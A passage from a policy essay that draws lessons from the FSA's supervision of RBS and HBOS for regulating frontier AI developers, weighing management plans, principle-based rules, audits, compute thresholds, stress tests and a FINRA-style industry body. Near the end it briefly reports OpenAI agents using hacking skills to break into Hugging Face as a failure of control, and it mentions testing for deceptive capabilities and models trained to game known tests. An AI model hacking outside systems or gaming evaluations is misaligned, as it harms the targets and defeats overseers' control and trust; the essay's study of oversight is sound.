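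That could change if nothing terrible happens for a while. Suppose developers release forty frontier models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 7% chance of one, the probability of forty safe releases would be 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5%, so the record is decent evidence that the risk was lower than that. But a 3% risk per release would produce the same record about 30% of the time. People would probably still find the record reassuring, as they did years of low mortgage defaults.

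Nobody is clearly responsible for adding up the risks from different developers. Suppose twelve developers each accept a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11% a year, but no single company's assessment includes that figure.

A developer might even treat its competitors' risks as a reason to proceed. Anthropic's policy allows this argument, subject to extra approval. If several companies reason this way, each can approve its own model while the total risk keeps rising. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinates some work on risk, but Thomas points out that it has no legal authority and cannot compel companies to join. Similarly, before 2007 the Bank of England's analysts could describe a danger across the banking system but could not make anyone act on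 it.

### Differences between banks and AI developers

Banks had decades of loan records and still got their risks badly wrong. AI developers have no past catastrophes to learn from, so they might do even worse. INSEAD Knowledge warns that, because they lack this history, developers who copy finance's quantitative risk models could overlook important dangers.

But the banks' records were part of the problem, because years of low losses produced precise estimates that a supervisor found hard to dispute. AI developers have no comparable figures to defend their assessments with. They can also test some dangers directly, for example by asking a model to attack a computer system in a laboratory, whereas a bank could not cause a recession to test its estimates. The lack of data makes developers' assessments less reliable but perhaps easier to challenge, if someone has the access and skill to do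 so.

Another difference is who gets hurt. Bank failures hurt outsiders too, but shareholders lost their own money first. An AI accident could do far more damage than the company responsible could ever pay for. Suppose that releasing a model six months early earns a developer an extra $10bn, but adds half a percentage point to the chance of an accident costing $4tn. The company is worth $500bn, so that is the most it can lose:

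Expected cost to the developer: 0.005 × $500bn = $2.5bn

Expected cost to everyone else: 0.005 × $3.5tn = $17.5bn

The developer gains $7.5bn on average, so it has a financial reason to release the model even if its assessment is perfectly accurate. This difference strengthens the case for outside control. Thomas adds that some of the harms would be irreversible. No payment could undo a pandemic, whereas the British government could put new capital into RBS after it failed.

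A more hopeful difference is that there are few AI developers. Thomas expects a regulator to watch perhaps a dozen of them much more closely than FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, can watch more than 3,000 firms. The cost would be manageable. By June 2011 the FSA had 23 people supervising RBS. At that rate, twelve developers would need 276 supervisors, who even at $1m each a year would cost about a fifth of FINRA's $1.3bn budget.

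The FSA's record is still a reason not to rely on having few firms to supervise. The FSA regulated many firms, but it knew that RBS was one of the most important and met it 511 times in less than four years. It failed to restrain RBS because of how supervisors used those meetings. When there are few firms, each is also politically powerful, as Thomas acknowledges.

### Management plans in place of detailed rules

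Someone could accept all this and still doubt that regulators would do better than developers, because the science is immature. A Council on Foreign Relations piece, co-written by former AI advisers to American government agencies, says there is no settled way to assess a frontier model. Models soon get top marks on the standard tests, the results carry unreported uncertainty, and a certificate issued one day may not apply to a system that changes the next. A detailed rulebook written now would probably contain serious mistakes, as Basel II did.

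*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) proposes management-based regulation, in which the law would require each firm to identify how its AI could cause harm, plan how to control those harms, carry out the plan, check the results and make corrections. It argues that AI is used in too many ways for fixed rules, the "guardrails" of the title, to cover them all. For example, a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from inferring race from people's zip codes, and might stop the developer from checking whether this had happened.

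Some evidence from other industries suggests that requiring companies to write their own safety plans works. Toxic pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and food poisoning fell after food companies had to adopt safety plans. But factories can measure their emissions, and doctors can count cases of food poisoning. Frontier developers are partly trying to prevent events that have never happened, so they and their regulators would take longer to find out that a plan was poor.

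The FSA's supervision of banks was already largely management-based, since it concentrated on systems and controls. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions", and they want auditors and regulators to see the records behind a firm's plan. They would also tighten control over an AI system that had already caused trouble, for instance by requiring a regulator to approve the firm's plan. This is much better than the FSA's practice of rewarding cooperative banks with fewer checks.

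However, the FSA did read banks' plans, and at RBS and HBOS it found some of the main dangers but left the banks to deal with them. Coglianese and Crum explain in detail what a firm should document, but say much less about when a regulator should overrule it. They accept that some fixed rules can accompany the plans where the right response is obvious, such as making a chatbot give a crisis hotline to a user who asks how to harm themselves.

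### Starting with principles and adding rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, make a careful case for beginning with broad principles, as the FSA did, but under much closer supervision. They have three recommendations for governments:

- Require frontier developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. A few requirements could be precise from the start, for example a list of what developers must report about their models.
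- Have regulators and independent experts closely oversee how developers apply the principles. A developer might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, and regulators might work permanently in its offices. They would need the power to correct bad practice.
- Urgently build up regulators' expertise, so that they can eventually judge a safety case without outside help.

As knowledge improves, regulators would replace some principles with rules. Schuett and colleagues would decide this separately for each requirement, based on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much firms need certainty and how far firms' interests match the public's. For example, rules about which training data to remove should stay general for now, because nobody fully knows which data make a model dangerous.

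Regulators can also start with detailed rules and move towards principles, as American nuclear regulators did after the Three Mile Island accident. But the nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology, and AI regulators don't have that advantage.

The plan rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say that governments might need more rules if any of them is wrong. The FSA's record bears on each:

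1. *The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.* This is a better reason for flexibility than the FSA had. Reckless property lending was an old danger, and supervisors described it accurately to HBOS in 2004.
2. *Many safety practices are new.* Basel II shows the danger of putting doubtful methods into detailed rules. But a simple leverage limit would have restrained RBS, so immature science is no reason to reject every simple rule.
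3. *Developers are best placed to invent safety practices.* Banks were also good at building risk models, and some used them to reduce their capital. A firm can be the best designer of a test and still be the wrong judge of the result.
4. *Developers' interests differ from the public's.* The banks' record strongly supports this. Schuett and colleagues are unsure whether it favours principles or rules, since firms can abuse discretion or exploit loopholes, and banks did both.
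5. *Regulators have limited expertise and information.* The FSA had the same problem and responded by relying on what banks told it. Schuett and colleagues want a cooperative relationship in which regulators learn from developers, while guarding against undue influence. HBOS's reputation for cooperation shows how delicate that would be.
6. *Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.* The FSA's record damages this assumption most.
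7. *Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.* This is plausible for a few very rich companies, as it was for large banks.

The FSA's treatment of RBS's capital shows the difficulty with the sixth assumption. Supervisors recognised that RBS's own estimate was too low, but did not make the bank hold all the capital that a better estimate implied. Recognising poor work may well be easier than writing a good rule, but without a rule it may be harder to tell a powerful company that its work is unacceptable. A regulator reading a safety case would also have to judge it on evidence the developer chose.

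#### If the oversight never arrives

Schuett and colleagues' recommendations depend on one another. If a government adopts the principles but not the close oversight, developers have a broad duty that they interpret for themselves, which is roughly how the FSA treated banks' growth and funding. This could easily happen by accident, because a legislature can pass a principle in one session, but recruiting and training people to enforce it takes years. The FSA announced a major increase in its supervisory staff only after Northern Rock had failed.

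American states have not adopted even the principles, since proposals for broad safety requirements failed in California and New York. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports under national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Europe imposes a broad duty and has some power to enforce it.

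A government that might not fund proper supervision should therefore rely more on simple rules from the start, even if they are crude. Schuett and colleagues mention limits on the computing power used to train a model, or a list of prohibited capabilities. Such rules still need some supervision. RBS broke an exact liquidity rule for more than a year before anyone noticed. But checking a number still takes less skill and less nerve than disputing a company's judgment about acceptable risk.

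### Remedies for particular failures

Each of the main proposals would fix a different part of what went wrong at the FSA.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Firms' wrong figures, such as RBS's liquidity returns | A standard that is too weak |
| Fixed limits | The gain from a low estimate of risk | Dangers that the limit doesn't measure |
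| Regulator-set tests | Firms choosing convenient assumptions | Dangers that the regulator hasn't thought of |
| Named executives | Failures for which nobody is personally accountable | Harm that punishment cannot undo |
| Supervised industry body | Shortage of skilled staff, and competition to cut corners | Standards that suit the whole industry but not the public |

An audit is independent only if the auditor is. The Council on Foreign Relations compares evaluators paid by the AI companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies of 2008, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. It would ban industry funding for defining what counts as safe and direct that money to shared testing equipment instead. The FSA's skilled-person reviews had a similar weakness, because the firm under review usually nominated the expert. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself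 and charging the developer for the audit.

Thresholds for computing power are the nearest thing in AI to a leverage ratio. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training to identify models that may pose systemic risk. A developer whose model meets it can argue that the model is an exception, but the European Commission decides whether it is. Schuett and colleagues warn that computing power is only a rough guide to capability, which is only a rough guide to danger. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, then after a little over two years a developer could produce it with fewer than 10²⁵.

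Regulators could also copy the output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. They could require a minimum level of security and a period of outside testing for every model above the threshold, whatever the results of the developer's own tests. Worrying results would add to these safeguards. The developer would then gain less from a low estimate of risk.

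The case for having regulators set AI safety tests draws partly on UK financial regulation. In *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Smakman (2024) compared how the UK regulates finance, medicines and carbon emissions. They conclude that regulators and independent bodies should lead in developing tests, because firms have a conflict of interest and may game their own measures. They also suggest that AI may need something like bank stress tests. If several developers failed the same test, the regulator would find a shared weakness that no developer could see from its own results.

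Bank stress tests work partly because everyone agrees what a loss is, and AI has no equally clear measure. Developers might also train their models to pass a test they know in advance, so regulators would have to keep some of it secret and change it often. The tests would achieve little if regulators were reluctant to act on the results. Davies and Smakman warn that giving regulators extra duties to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety without much public benefit, and the FSA was under similar pressure.

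Making named executives responsible could weaken the private incentive to cut corners. Anthropic already has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but the company chooses that person, whereas British regulators must approve senior bankers. The case of RBS's directors suggests that a general duty to be careful would be hard to enforce after a disaster. It would be easier to enforce a requirement that an executive sign specific statements before release, for example that the company gave the model its best available tools during testing. An investigator could check whether such a statement was true without proving that the decision to release was unreasonable.

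### An industry regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American firms that trade securities. Almost every such firm has to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules.

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that, days later, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind.

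Thomas has worked out how such a body might operate. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above a certain size to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would become the regulator. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. Small changes to tests could take effect at once, though the agency could reverse them. Larger changes would need public comment and then the agency's approval. If a model scored above a threshold for biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. If the developer skipped them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company.

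This would address the competitive pressure that Thomas blames for weak safety commitments, because every company would face the same requirements. Fees from the industry would also let the regulator pay salaries that governments can't match. Britain's experience supports Thomas's insistence that the government agency have the final say. The Securities and Investments Board, which oversaw British finance's self-regulatory organisations before the FSA, at first could not make them amend a rule.

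Even so, a dozen companies would help write their own rules. FINRA has more than 3,000 members with differing interests, and its predecessor still had to reform its board after a 1994 scandal over dealers who kept their trading margins wide. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, thinks such a body could only be part of the answer, and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would keep few competitors out. But the members might still all prefer a weak standard, just as British banks lobbied for softer capital rules even though they competed fiercely with each other.

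The libertarian Cato Institute objects that self-regulation of this kind tends to turn into government control. When Congress set up the American system in the 1930s, the SEC's chairman wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. After self-regulation fell short, Congress gave the SEC much more power over the industry's rules and punishments in 1975.

The US Constitution adds to this pressure because it generally bars Congress from giving coercive powers to a private body without public supervision. A federal appeals court has found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private AI regulator that could block a model's release would need similar supervision, and would lose some of the speed that made self-regulation attractive.

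People who have studied the FSA may find the drift towards government control less worrying than Cato does. Britain also moved from industry bodies to a public regulator, and Cato accepts that some of the American change was justified. Cato's objection to putting too many functions in one body is more persuasive. An organisation that writes the tests, investigates breaches, judges disputes and punishes companies would have enormous power and few internal checks.

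Cato would instead create several specialised private bodies, each under an existing federal agency. One for cyberattacks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Private experts would develop and run tests, but the government would make or promptly review any decision to block a model or punish a company. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set the thresholds and minimum tests that apply to everyone.

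That division could recreate the gap between the Bank of England and the FSA. OpenAI's agents used hacking skills to break into Hugging Face, but the incident was also a failure to control the agents. Cato suggests agencies for cyber and biological risks but none for loss of control. If the Center noticed a danger that crossed these boundaries, other agencies would have the power to stop the model, and each might think another was responsible. Cato's plan would need something like the remedies Turner considered for the gap between the Bank and the FSA, such as a duty to reply formally to warnings.
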